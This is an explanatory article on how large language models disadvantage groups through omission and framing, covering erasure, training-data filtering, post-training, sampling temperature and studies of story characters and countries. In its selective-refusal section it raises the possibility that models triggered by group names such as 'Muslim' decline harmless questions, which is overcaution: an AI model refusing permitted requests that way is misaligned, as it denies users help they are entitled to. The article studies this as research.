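# Bias by omission and framing in large language models, and its effects on decisions about people

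## What omission and framing are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using ratings from people or other programs, in a stage called post-training. People use LLMs to write letters and reports, shorten long documents, rank job applicants and get advice. The models' output can put a group of people at a disadvantage through omission or framing, even when it contains no insult or false statement. Omission is leaving out a group, fact, history or viewpoint that the task gave reason to include. Framing is selecting and wording facts in a way that makes one reading of them seem natural.

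In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that summarises an article about a police shooting and ends with "He then died in an officer-involved shooting." They compare this with "police officers shot and killed him." Both sentences can be true, but a reader of the program's version learns only that a man died, that somebody fired a gun and that an officer was somehow involved. The sentence would also be true if an officer had fired and missed and a bystander's bullet had killed the man. The wording also makes the event seem routine. "Died" is the verb used for illness and old age, and "officer-involved shooting" sounds like a standard category of incident, such as "traffic collision", so the death doesn't seem to need an explanation.

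Journalists wrote this way long before LLMs did. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) examines US television news and lists four ways to obscure the sentence "a police officer killed a man": the passive voice ("a man was killed by a police officer"), dropping the agent ("a man was killed"), turning the action into a noun ("officer-involved shooting"), and using a verb that needs no agent ("a man died"). The imagined summary combines "died" with "officer-involved shooting". It contains no passive verb, so a style rule against the passive would not exclude it.

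Reporters use these forms for all sorts of deaths, so the researchers compared coverage of police killings with coverage of civilian gun homicides in which the suspect's name was known. In about 200,000 stories from 2013 to 2019, at least one of the four forms appeared in 35.6% of those about police killings and 28.8% of those about civilian homicides. In an online experiment with 2,402 people, participants who read an obscuring version held the officer less responsible and were less supportive of penalties. When participants read that the dead man had a weapon, the effect was smaller, and only the wordings that left the officer out altogether still made a measurable difference.

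The vague phrasing probably starts with the police. Moreno-Medina and colleagues matched statements from six police departments to the news coverage that followed and found that vaguer statements were associated with vaguer coverage. In 2021, a Los Angeles police officer fired a bullet that went through a wall and killed a 14-year-old girl, Valentina Orellana-Peralta. The department tweeted that a round had gone through a wall and that officers then found a victim "who was struck by gunfire", leaving readers to infer that the round had hit her. An LLM that learns from such coverage, or summarises it, can reproduce this phrasing, and some police departments now use LLMs to draft their reports.

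### Representational and allocational harm

Representational harm comes from how a text or system portrays a group or leaves it out. Allocational harm occurs when a group receives fewer jobs, loans, services or other goods. Sentences like the one in the summary do representational harm if they change how the public thinks about people whom police kill. If a compensation board relies on the summary and turns down the man's family, the harm is also allocational, because the family loses money.

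Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguished allocational harm from representational harm in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in December 2017 (Gizmodo, 2017). Her example of allocational harm was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. One of her examples of representational harm was software that labels East Asian people as blinking when they smile, which she considered harmful even though it denies nobody a loan. She also described how representational harm can lead to allocational harm. Latanya Sweeney had found in 2013 that a search for a "black-sounding" name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who looks up an applicant may see such an advertisement and draw a conclusion about them.

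*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) credits the distinction between allocational and representational harm to Crawford and to 2017 work by Barocas and others. Its definition of representational harm explicitly covers absence, as when a system "fails to recognize [social groups'] existence altogether". The paper also reviews 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, and four proposed a way to measure it. Many authors justified studying stereotypes by pointing to hiring software whose decisions they had not examined.

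Researchers do not agree on exactly where allocational harm ends and representational harm begins. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, treat a summariser's tendency to drop one gender as allocational, reasoning that visibility is itself a good once people get their news through automatic summaries. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, class the omission of a group's language and experiences as representational harm. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "allocational" in a third way, for a model that performs better on data about the majority gender. Reserving the term for jobs, loans, services and similar goods helps readers distinguish losses that researchers have measured from those they have only inferred.

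### Absence, framing and markedness before computing

In 1976 George Gerbner and Larry Gross introduced the term "symbolic annihilation" for a group's absence from the media. In their view, appearing in the media gives a group social existence, and a group that never appears lacks it. In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman extended the idea and argued that media bias works through omission, trivialisation and condemnation. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, place their study of LLMs in this line of media research. They point out that most bias tests for LLMs look for the presence of something, such as a slur, a stereotype or a partisan opinion, so a model that never mentions a group easily passes such tests.

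The usual definition of framing comes from a 1993 article by Robert Entman. In the passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, he describes framing as picking out certain parts of a situation and giving them prominence in a text. The choice favours one account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. In the police example, "died in an officer-involved shooting" doesn't say who caused the death, so the reader has nobody to judge. "Police officers shot and killed him" identifies the officers as the cause, which raises the question of whether they were justified.

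Framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and leaving out others, so framing and omission overlap. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, separate them by asking who is absent from a text and how the text presents those who appear. They tested LLMs on ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. Models often confirmed a cross-border tie when asked a yes-or-no question, but described the community as belonging to one country when the question was open. Because the models could often confirm the tie, a test of factual knowledge would have missed the problem.

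Markedness, which Prague school linguists developed as a concept in the 1930s, explains how a text can treat one group as normal without stating it. In a pair of words, the unmarked one is the default and the marked one adds information. "Lion" can mean an animal of either sex, while "lioness" means only a female. Similarly, an unmarked group of people is the default and goes unnamed, while a marked group is named and described as a departure from it. Gallegos and colleagues mention the "male-as-norm" practice, in which feminine words are derived from masculine ones. They also mention that translation software may turn the English "I am happy" into the masculine French "je suis heureux" when nothing indicates that the speaker is a man. Blodgett and colleagues apply the same idea to ways of speaking, some of which are treated as ordinary and others as incorrect or uneducated.

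Steen and Markert gave a summarisation model two versions of a news article that differed in the gender of the people in it. The model's summary of the female version described Melissa Levin as the company's first female executive, a claim with no basis in the article. Its summary of the male version did not mention gender.

### The six parts of erasure

Omission is a fairly neutral term. Liu and colleagues define a more serious charge, erasure, as omission or de-emphasis that repeats a past or present injustice. Their definition has six parts, and anyone who alleges erasure has to specify each of them.

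| Part | Meaning | In the police-shooting summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Who or what the text supposedly erases | The officers' role in the death |
| Object of analysis | The place to look for the erasure | The summary that the program produced |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that the text ought not to repeat | The media's habit of playing down deadly force by police |
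| Base knowledge | The information that the text ought to reflect | The article that the program summarised |
| Alternative | A version that fits the base knowledge and repeats the pattern less | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | What makes the target less prominent than in the alternative | "Died" and "officer-involved shooting" in place of officers who "shot and killed" |

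The target of an omission is not always the one it harms. When a summary hides police officers' part in a man's death, the officers lose nothing, but the man's family and others who live with the same kind of policing have a grievance. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case in writing about colonialism, where leaving out the colonial powers harms Indigenous communities rather than the powers themselves.

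Taking base knowledge into account avoids blaming the program unfairly. Early news reports often do not identify who fired. If the article did not, the program could not responsibly name the officers in its summary, and the complaint should be about the article or the police statement behind it.

The background conditions need separate evidence, or else any disliked omission could count as erasure. Some evidence exists for police killings. Besides the television study, *Adding Insult to Injury* (2022) examined officials' first statements after deaths in 2016 in which the victim posed no threat when killed. Officials frequently obscured the use of force or claimed there had been a threat.

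People are most likely to disagree about the alternative version. The magazine City Journal has published the opposite worry, that a few words at the top of a story can turn the public against lawful uses of force. Suppose the article reported that the man had fired at the officers. Then "police officers shot and killed him" leaves out a fact that matters to the judgement. In the experiment by Moreno-Medina and colleagues, participants held the officer less responsible when the story mentioned a weapon. "Police officers shot and killed him after he fired at them" would probably satisfy both sides. The definition cannot settle such a dispute, but it requires critics to write down the version they would have preferred, so that others can object to it. Liu and colleagues examined nine earlier papers on erasure in language software and found that authors rarely wrote down such a version.

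De-emphasis can also involve adding words. When the British diver Tom Daley announced in 2013 that he was in a relationship with a man, he said he still fancied girls, but most newspapers falsely called him gay, which erased his bisexuality. A label can also be accurate but too general, as when image software tags a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street". Wording can also emphasise the wrong thing. Airbnb once regretted that hosts had turned guests away because of the colour of their skin, which attributes the rejections to the guests' skin rather than the hosts' racism.

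### Why an omission needs a standard

Every summary leaves out most of its source, and some omissions, such as the name of the street where a shooting took place, are unfair to nobody. Wingate and colleagues note that all answers must omit something, so a critic needs some basis for deciding which omissions matter. For theirs, they asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they expected religion to come up in answers to various personal questions. This avoids imposing the researchers' own ideal, but people's expectations depend partly on what they usually read and hear.

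The choice of standard can reverse a verdict on whether a program is biased. Steen and Markert showed this with simple summarising programs they wrote. One picked three sentences at random, so it could not add any bias. Another, named "Sexist", deliberately picked the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and those with the most female words from family articles. They then compared the share of male words in the summaries with the share a fair program should produce.

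If fairness means an even split between male and female words, the random program was off by 15 percentage points on one large news collection and the sexist program by only 2. This happened because about 62% of the gendered words in the articles were male. The random program reproduced that imbalance, while the sexist program happened to offset it by adding women to family stories. Measuring against the articles' own proportions worked better: the random program's gap fell to 2 points and the sexist program's rose to 10. But a program that took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, without regard to gender, scored worse than the sexist program, with a gap of 14 points.

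Steen and Markert prefer to judge a summariser against its source, because a summary that corrects the source's imbalance no longer represents the source faithfully. They do not present this as the only defensible view. An editor who thinks the news already neglects women might well want the summaries to compensate.

### Counterfactual pairs

The experiment with the sexist program shows why ordinary text is poorly suited to testing for bias. Articles about men and articles about women differ in subject, so a difference between their summaries may come from the articles or from the program. Researchers therefore use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name or pronoun. If the summaries of the two versions differ systematically, the difference comes from the model. Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683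 news documents, with different assignments of gender. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' notes on 617 older people in London. One pair describes the same 87-year-old, who cannot move around the flat unaided, as Mrs Smith in one version and Mr Smith in the other.

The idea behind these tests is counterfactual fairness, which Rickman takes from earlier work by Matt Kusner and colleagues:

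```
P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | A = a, X = x)  =  P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | A = a, X = x)
for every output y and every other group a′
```

A is the protected trait, such as gender, and a is the person's actual gender. X stands for everything else in the record. Ŷ is the system's output, and the arrow means "with the trait set to this value". The left side is the probability that the system gives output y for Mrs Smith as she is. The right side is the probability that it would give that output if she were a man and the rest of her record stayed the same. The system is fair to her if the two are equal for every possible output. The formula compares probabilities because an LLM can answer the same request differently each time. If 70 of 100 summaries of Mrs Smith's notes mention her mobility, about 70 of 100 summaries of Mr Smith's notes should too, but any single pair of summaries may differ by chance.

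Applying this to text takes more work than applying it to a yes-or-no loan decision, because two summaries can differ in many harmless ways and researchers have to decide which differences to count. Gallegos and colleagues therefore define a looser property, invariance, which requires the outputs for the two groups to be identical on a chosen measure. The measure can itself be biased. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive or negative a text is, and discarded one because it gave different scores to the original notes and their gender-swapped copies.

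Swapping gender also doesn't work in some cases. Rickman removed notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable situation. This keeps the comparison clean but excludes cases in which gender may matter a great deal.

A more serious limitation is that a counterfactual pair detects only unequal treatment. Suppose researchers change the dead man's name in the police article to suggest a different race, and both summaries still read "died in an officer-involved shooting". The test shows no difference, even though both summaries omit the officers' role. Detecting that omission requires something like the comparison with a better alternative.

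### Inclusion bias and linguistic bias

Paired summaries can differ in content or in wording. Inclusion bias, a form of omission, means including different information for different groups when the source facts are the same. Linguistic bias, a form of framing, means describing the same facts in different words for different groups. For example, if Mr Smith's summary mentions that he cannot move around his flat unaided and Mrs Smith's leaves this out, the summaries show inclusion bias. If both mention the problem, but he is "unable to move around independently" and she "needs some help at home", they show linguistic bias.

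Steen and Markert introduced the term inclusion bias with a narrower meaning: a person's apparent group changes the odds that a summary mentions them at all. In the seven model versions they tested, gender shifted those odds by at most 4%. Bias showed up mainly in details the models invented, such as "first female executive". They also defined a broader category, representation bias, which covers any difference between summaries of matched articles, and cautioned that such a difference need not be harmful. For example, English grammar alone produces some differences through "he" and "she".

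Rickman shifted the question from which people a summary mentions to which facts it gives about one person, which is the question that matters for decisions about care. He counted words from lists on themes such as physical and mental health to detect inclusion bias, and compared the frequencies of individual words to detect linguistic bias. These measures do not always separate the two forms of bias. If a model describes a woman's illness in a phrase that is not on the health list, the illness is counted as missing. He found no gender differences in summaries by Meta's Llama 3, but summaries by Google's Gemma, a model of similar size from the same year, focused more on men's health problems than on women's and described men's more directly.

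## How training and text generation produce gaps and defaults

Developers build an LLM by collecting text, filtering it, training a model to predict it and adjusting the model in post-training. When someone asks a question, the program picks one of the many answers the model could produce. Each of these steps can reduce how well some groups and viewpoints are represented, and later steps rarely restore what earlier ones removed.

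### Collection

Training data usually starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the most frequent sites in the archive include Blogspot, Wikipedia and eBay, and it leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. People who write mainly in private groups and messaging apps therefore contribute little to it.

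English is over-represented on the web, and more so in training data. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that English accounts for 25.9% of internet users. But 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, compared with 6.0% in Spanish, the next most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that a Common Crawl release from late 2025 was 42% English, with Russian next at 6%. Developers then mix in other sources. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) reports that English made up about 93% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2. Those models date from 2020 and 2023, and the training data of most leading models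 since then is not public.

Tens of millions of people speak Javanese. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a multilingual web collection called mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English but only 600,000 of Javanese. The Javanese text is roughly as long as a few novels.

People who share a language don't get equal coverage either. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used an LLM to label 860,000 web documents by cultural content and place. Among Spanish documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 31.5% were about Spain and 13.5% about Mexico, which has more than twice Spain's population. Across all languages, the 50 most frequent places included only one in Africa and one in South America. This second result is weaker evidence because the researchers sampled equal numbers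 of documents from every language except English, which lowers South America's rank because most of its people share just two languages, Spanish and Portuguese.

Nayeem and Rafiei trace a more modest default, American English, through every stage of training and text generation. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six training collections. American spellings made up between 73% (Wikipedia) and 87% (a collection of books) of the total, although schools and governments in India, Nigeria and many other countries follow British conventions. This default probably does little harm to most people, but it is useful to study because researchers can count spellings at every stage, which is far harder to do with viewpoints.

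### Filtering

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, pornography and repetition, so developers discard most of it. The crudest tool is a blocklist, which removes any page containing a listed word. Google researchers used one to build C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and others found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually.

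Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training collections, including C4 with and without its blocklist, for African American Language. The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%. It cut the number of documents that an automatic detector classed as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%.

The detector makes many mistakes, though. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of African American Language in only 45% of the documents to which it gave a probability of 50–60%, and in 23% of those to which it gave a probability over 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true loss could therefore be larger or smaller than 37%, but the blocklist also reduced all 17 grammatical features that a separate program counted.

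The documents that survived often represent African American Language badly, so a model trained on them gets a limited and distorted picture of how people talk. About 12% of the documents the detector picked out shared long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. The native speakers thought 51% of the documents in which they found its features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts by corporate social media accounts imitating the language.

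Newer collections rely on quality classifiers. Developers show a small program examples of good text, the program scores every web page by its resemblance to them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a collection called DCLM, for which the good examples were artificial instructions and answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. For FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 rated pages for educational value and a classifier learned from its ratings. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that this filtering kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3's ratings thus determined which pages later models could learn from in this collection.

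By Deas and colleagues' count, African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. Some drop is expected, since FineWeb-Edu favours textbook-like prose. But developers also train general-purpose models on it because it can raise test scores. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that, for a small model, FineWeb-Edu raised scores on exam-style tests while DCLM did better on common-sense ones, so the developers settled on a 60/40 mix. Deas and colleagues suspect that such tests contain hardly any African American Language. If so, developers who filter it out won't see their scores fall.

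They also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American documents lower scores. This result is tentative because the African American documents were about a third shorter on average, and the researchers chose them with the same unreliable detector. In a second test, most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday African American speech above tweets and lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

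### Post-training

Post-training usually begins with examples of requests and good answers. People or other models then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones.

Much of the material for this stage has little to do with any particular place or culture. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of the web documents they labelled, 12% of requests in a popular instruction collection, 18% in a collection for preference training and under 1% in one for reasoning. About 42% of the labelled instruction requests were mathematics. The fall from 65% to 12% is partly an artefact of labelling whole web documents but only the requests in the later collections, since a long page is more likely than a one-line question to mention a festival or a local dish. The fall is also not inevitable, since 68% of requests had cultural content in the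 Aya collection, for which a large international community wrote requests in many languages.

The people who rate answers are also a small and particular group. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) points out that developers choose the raters and write their instructions, so post-training replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of far fewer people. Public votes have a similar problem. *Whose Facts Count?* examined 600 conversations from the site behind Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on models' answers. Of these conversations, 76% were in English, and only one each was in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. The votes rank finished models, so they affect training only to the extent that developers tune their models to climb the rankings.

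Preference training can also shrink the range of answers. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and 73% of raters prefer A. The standard scoring method turns that majority into a one-point lead for A. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best trade-off is:

```
new probability  ∝  old probability × e^(score / β)
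```

β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model gives answer A 73% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.5, A rises to 88%. If β is 0.1, B appears about once in 22,000 answers, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it.

Real training is more complicated than this, and direct evidence is limited. Nayeem and Rafiei compared the probabilities that ten models gave to pairs of sentences differing only in a British or American form. All ten gave the British version a lower probability, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. The models formed five pairs, each with one model from before post-training and one from after, and the gap was larger after post-training in every pair. American forms also made up 76% of the relevant words in 21 post-training collections. These results fit the idea that post-training strengthens a default, but the comparison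 can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the additional text.

### Selective refusal

Post-training also teaches models to decline harmful requests, but they decline more often for some target groups than for others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested this on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The study inserted 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, to make 32,800 requests.

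GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all refused requests about Jews or Muslims most often among religious groups, and requests about Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among those with the fewest. Gemini and Llama refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

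A refusal here protects the group, so the immediate disadvantage falls on groups such as the French, about whom the models wrote abuse more readily. But if a model responds more to the word "Muslim" or "transgender" than to what the user wants, it may also decline harmless questions and so omit those groups from ordinary answers. Khorramrouz and Levy did not test this, since every request asked for something harmful. They also ran each request only once, and their automatic labels, though close to human judgement for outright refusals, were poor at separating full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer.

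### Generation

Even a model that has learned a fair range of answers may not show it. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how closely the program follows those probabilities. With p for an option's learned probability and T for the temperature, the chance of choosing option i is:

```
p_i^(1/T)  /  (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all options j)
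```

At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with its learned probability. At 0.5, it first squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most likely option.

Suppose someone asks what a bride wears, and the model has learned four answers in the same proportions as in its training text:

| Answer | Learned probability | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest |
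| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A white gown | 70% | 82.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| A red sari | 20% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| A Chinese qipao | 7% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Nigerian aso-oke cloth | 3% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

If a thousand people ask, about 30 hear of aso-oke at a temperature of 1, about two at 0.5, and none when the program always picks the likeliest answer. The training text was a fair sample in this example, so the near-total omission comes entirely from the temperature setting. Khorramrouz and Levy list default temperatures of 0.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and for the hosting service they used for Llama, and 1.0 for GPT-4o, so the amount of omission depends on the product.

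The example treats each answer as a single choice, but the program applies the temperature at every token, so the figures are exact only if the answers diverge at one token. A temperature above 1 makes both rare answers and mistakes more common, and no setting can produce an answer whose probability is zero.

Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for the American default in finished answers. They asked ten models encyclopaedia-style questions, requested answers in "English", and used a program to class each answer as closer to American or British usage. Depending on the model, 69% to 79% of answers were classed as American. These figures count whole answers and the earlier ones count words, so the two can't be compared to tell whether generation enlarged the imbalance. When the researchers asked for British English, the American share fell from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o, but only from 74% to 70% for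 StableLM 2, a much smaller model from a British developer. StableLM 2 splits the tested words into tokens exactly as GPT-4 does, using about 5% more tokens for British spellings than for American ones, so a developer who reuses a component can also inherit its defaults.

### Whether harmful bias is inevitable

Resnik argues that harmful bias follows from the design of LLMs, and that no repair can remove it while that design stays the same. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of human text, and Resnik reasons that a model can't do this well without picking up the patterns of thought behind the text. Those patterns include prejudice as well as grammar and facts.

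Resnik gives three statements about nurses that are all statistically true in the United States: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two merely happen to be true. Using the second is harmless, but a guest who assumes that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit is relying on a stereotype. Resnik argues that training on prediction alone gives a model no basis for telling the three apart, because in the training text they are all just words that occur together.

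Resnik argues that post-training doesn't solve this because preference training includes a penalty designed to keep the model close to the original. He cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others, in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in their dialect.

One objection is that human text also contains norms. People write that it is rude to assume a woman is a nurse, and a model could learn from this which associations to avoid using. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn this, but he doesn't accept good answers as evidence that they do, because a model can answer well and still be biased internally.

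The evidence from American English supports the view that models reproduce the imbalances in their data, because the direction of the effect was the same in nearly every test. But the size of the effect varied, and models differ more on more harmful biases. GPT-4o had no significant gender gap in refusals, while two rival models did. Gemma's care summaries differed by gender while Llama 3's did not, and bias in hiring tests has changed from one generation of models to the next. Models that share a basic design should not differ this much if the design alone determined bias, so developers' choices evidently affect how much bias reaches the output, and in which direction.

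Resnik could reply that a model that passes one test may fail another, as in Hofmann's study. That is a good reason not to generalise from a single audit, but it doesn't show that every LLM will treat people unfairly in every task. For someone whose care depends on an LLM's summary, a test of that summarising task is more useful than a general conclusion about LLMs.

The argument also assumes that developers train on a huge and largely unselected sample of human text, and Resnik accepts that the conclusion could change if they chose text that produces less bias. Developers now select heavily. FineWeb-Edu, for example, keeps less than a tenth of its source text. But its developers selected for educational value, and their filtering removed most of the African American Language in the source.

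## Whom and what models leave out

A prompt such as "The Black woman works as a ..." can't reveal whom a model leaves out, because the prompt has already named the group. To measure absence, researchers use open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story about a doctor, and count who appears. Open-ended prompts also reveal more about recent models. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), who collected over 650,000 open-ended stories from 23 models, report that the well-known bias tests are largely outdated for recent models. In most of those tests, a model has to recognise a stereotype or complete a set sentence.

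Researchers have to decide how often a group or viewpoint should appear, which is harder than counting how often it does, and they have chosen very different standards.

### Characters in stories

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five models between August and November 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. *Nature Communications* published a version of the study in January 2026, but much newer models have long since replaced all five.

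The 100 prompts covered school, work and relationships, and none specified race, gender or sexual orientation. One was for a story about "an American doctor who works an overtime shift at the ICU". Half were neutral about power, like the one about the doctor, and half gave one character an advantage over another, as when a star student mentors a struggling one.

The researchers inferred race from first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their own race. About 75% of voters named Sarah are White, so each Sarah in a story counted as 0.75 of a White character, and the other groups shared the remaining 0.25. For the neutral stories, they then calculated a representation ratio:

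```
representation ratio  =  group's share of characters / group's share of the population
```

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of characters equals its share of the population, and 0.5 means it is half that. In ChatGPT 3.5's stories about students, 71.0% of characters counted as White. White people made up 59.3% of the US population in census figures for 2021, so the ratio is 71.0 / 59.3, or 1.20. The 71.0% figure was the lowest White share for any model and topic. The highest was 84.1%, in PaLM 2's stories about relationships, a ratio of 1.42.

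A small part of this excess comes from the method. White people make up 63.9% of the Florida voters, so drawing names at random from the voter records would produce a ratio of 1.08. The median ratios across the five models were higher, at about 1.25 for stories about students and 1.34 for stories about work.

The lowest median for any racial group was 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work. This figure is less reliable because the voter records have no such category, so the researchers had to estimate it from the names of people on Wikipedia. The evidence on gender is more direct because it comes from pronouns and titles. Less than 0.5% of characters had non-binary pronouns in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in stories about students. Writers also use "they" when they don't want to specify someone's gender, so the true share of non-binary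 characters may be lower.

The models did write about some of these groups when the prompt included a weaker role. The table shows how often two names appeared in the five models' stories about students. About 72% of Florida voters named Maria are Latino.

| Role | Sarah | Maria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student who excels, in a neutral story | 11,699 | 550 |
| Star student who mentors another | 10,925 | 364 |
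| Struggling student who gets help | 5,939 | 13,580 |

Across both roles in the mentoring stories, Maria appeared almost as often as Sarah (13,944 times against 16,864), so a representation ratio for all characters would not have shown that Maria was hardly ever the star.

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same stories for foreign characters. Among the 250,000 neutral stories, they found 210 with a character whom the text linked to another country. Another 11,620 mentioned a foreign country only in some other way, such as a cuisine, a language or a holiday destination. The 210 stories are 1.8% of the neutral stories that mention a foreign country, and the researchers contrast this figure with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad. The two percentages can't show how far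 the models under-represent immigrants, because the 1.8% excludes stories that mention no foreign country, and a 100-word story rarely says where anyone was born.

In stories with unequal roles, foreign characters were in the weaker role 8,919 times and in the stronger one 145 times. The prompts probably explain some of this, because they called the stronger character "American" and left only the other character's nationality open. Nguyen and colleagues therefore generated 292,500 new stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn. A foreign character appeared in 1.4% of stories when the helper was from the United States and in only about 0.05% when the helper was from elsewhere, which suggests that the wording of the original prompts wasn't the whole explanation.

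GPT-4.1 Nano put a foreigner in the weaker role 1.4% of the time, less than half the 3.6% rate among the 2023 stories with unequal roles. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the newer model behaves much like the older ones, but they compare its 1.4% with the 1.8% rate across all the 2023 stories, half of which were neutral and had no weaker role.

### Countries and cities

Researchers can measure how much an LLM leaves out countries without generating any text, because the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave ten early models, including GPT-2, the start of a sentence such as "I live in" or "I am from". They recorded the probability that each of 127 countries would come next and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. They repeated this with 955 wordings and combined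 the results, so that the outcome didn't depend on any single phrase.

They compared each probability with the country's share of English speakers, since the models had learned from English text. A country counted as erased if:

```
share of English speakers / model's probability  >  3
```

A country with 6% of the English speakers would count as erased if the model gave it a probability below 2%. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Per English speaker, Canada's probability was about 35 times Pakistan's.

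None of the ten models erased 105 of the 127 countries. All ten erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, and the size of the model made little difference. To measure how serious the erasure was, Schwöbel and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to larger populations:

```
erasure score  =  sum of  share × log(share / probability)  over all erased countries
```

Suppose one country has 6% of English speakers and a probability of 1.5%, and another has 0.06% and 0.015%. Both appear a quarter as often as they should, but the first adds 0.083 to the score and the second only 0.0008.

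Both the cut-off and the standard of comparison affect the result. Schwöbel and colleagues chose a cut-off of 3 for mathematical reasons and point out that a US guideline on discrimination in hiring would imply 1.25, which could only lengthen the list of erased countries. GPT-NeoX, one of the larger models, had an erasure score of 0.46 against the numbers of English speakers but only 0.08 against the frequency of country names in its training text, so it had largely reproduced the proportions in that text.

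Liu and colleagues object that the study gives no clear reason why the probabilities should match population figures rather than, for example, reflect where the model's users live. They also ask whether it measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them. One argument for using the number of English speakers is that they are the people who could truthfully write "I live in Pakistan" in English if they lived there. But the figures include people who speak English as a second language, are often self-reported and cover very different levels of proficiency. If the figures counted only native speakers, Pakistan would probably not be on the list.

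In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues at Google asked the company's 2023 model PaLM 2 for travel advice, using realistic prompts such as "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" None of the 280 answers recommended a city in West, Central or East Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia or Polynesia. Southern European cities appeared in 48.9% of answers. London was the only northern European city the model recommended, and Paris accounted for 94% of its recommendations in western Europe. The researchers set the temperature to 0.7, which favours the most likely answers, so the model may have given other cities some probability without naming them.

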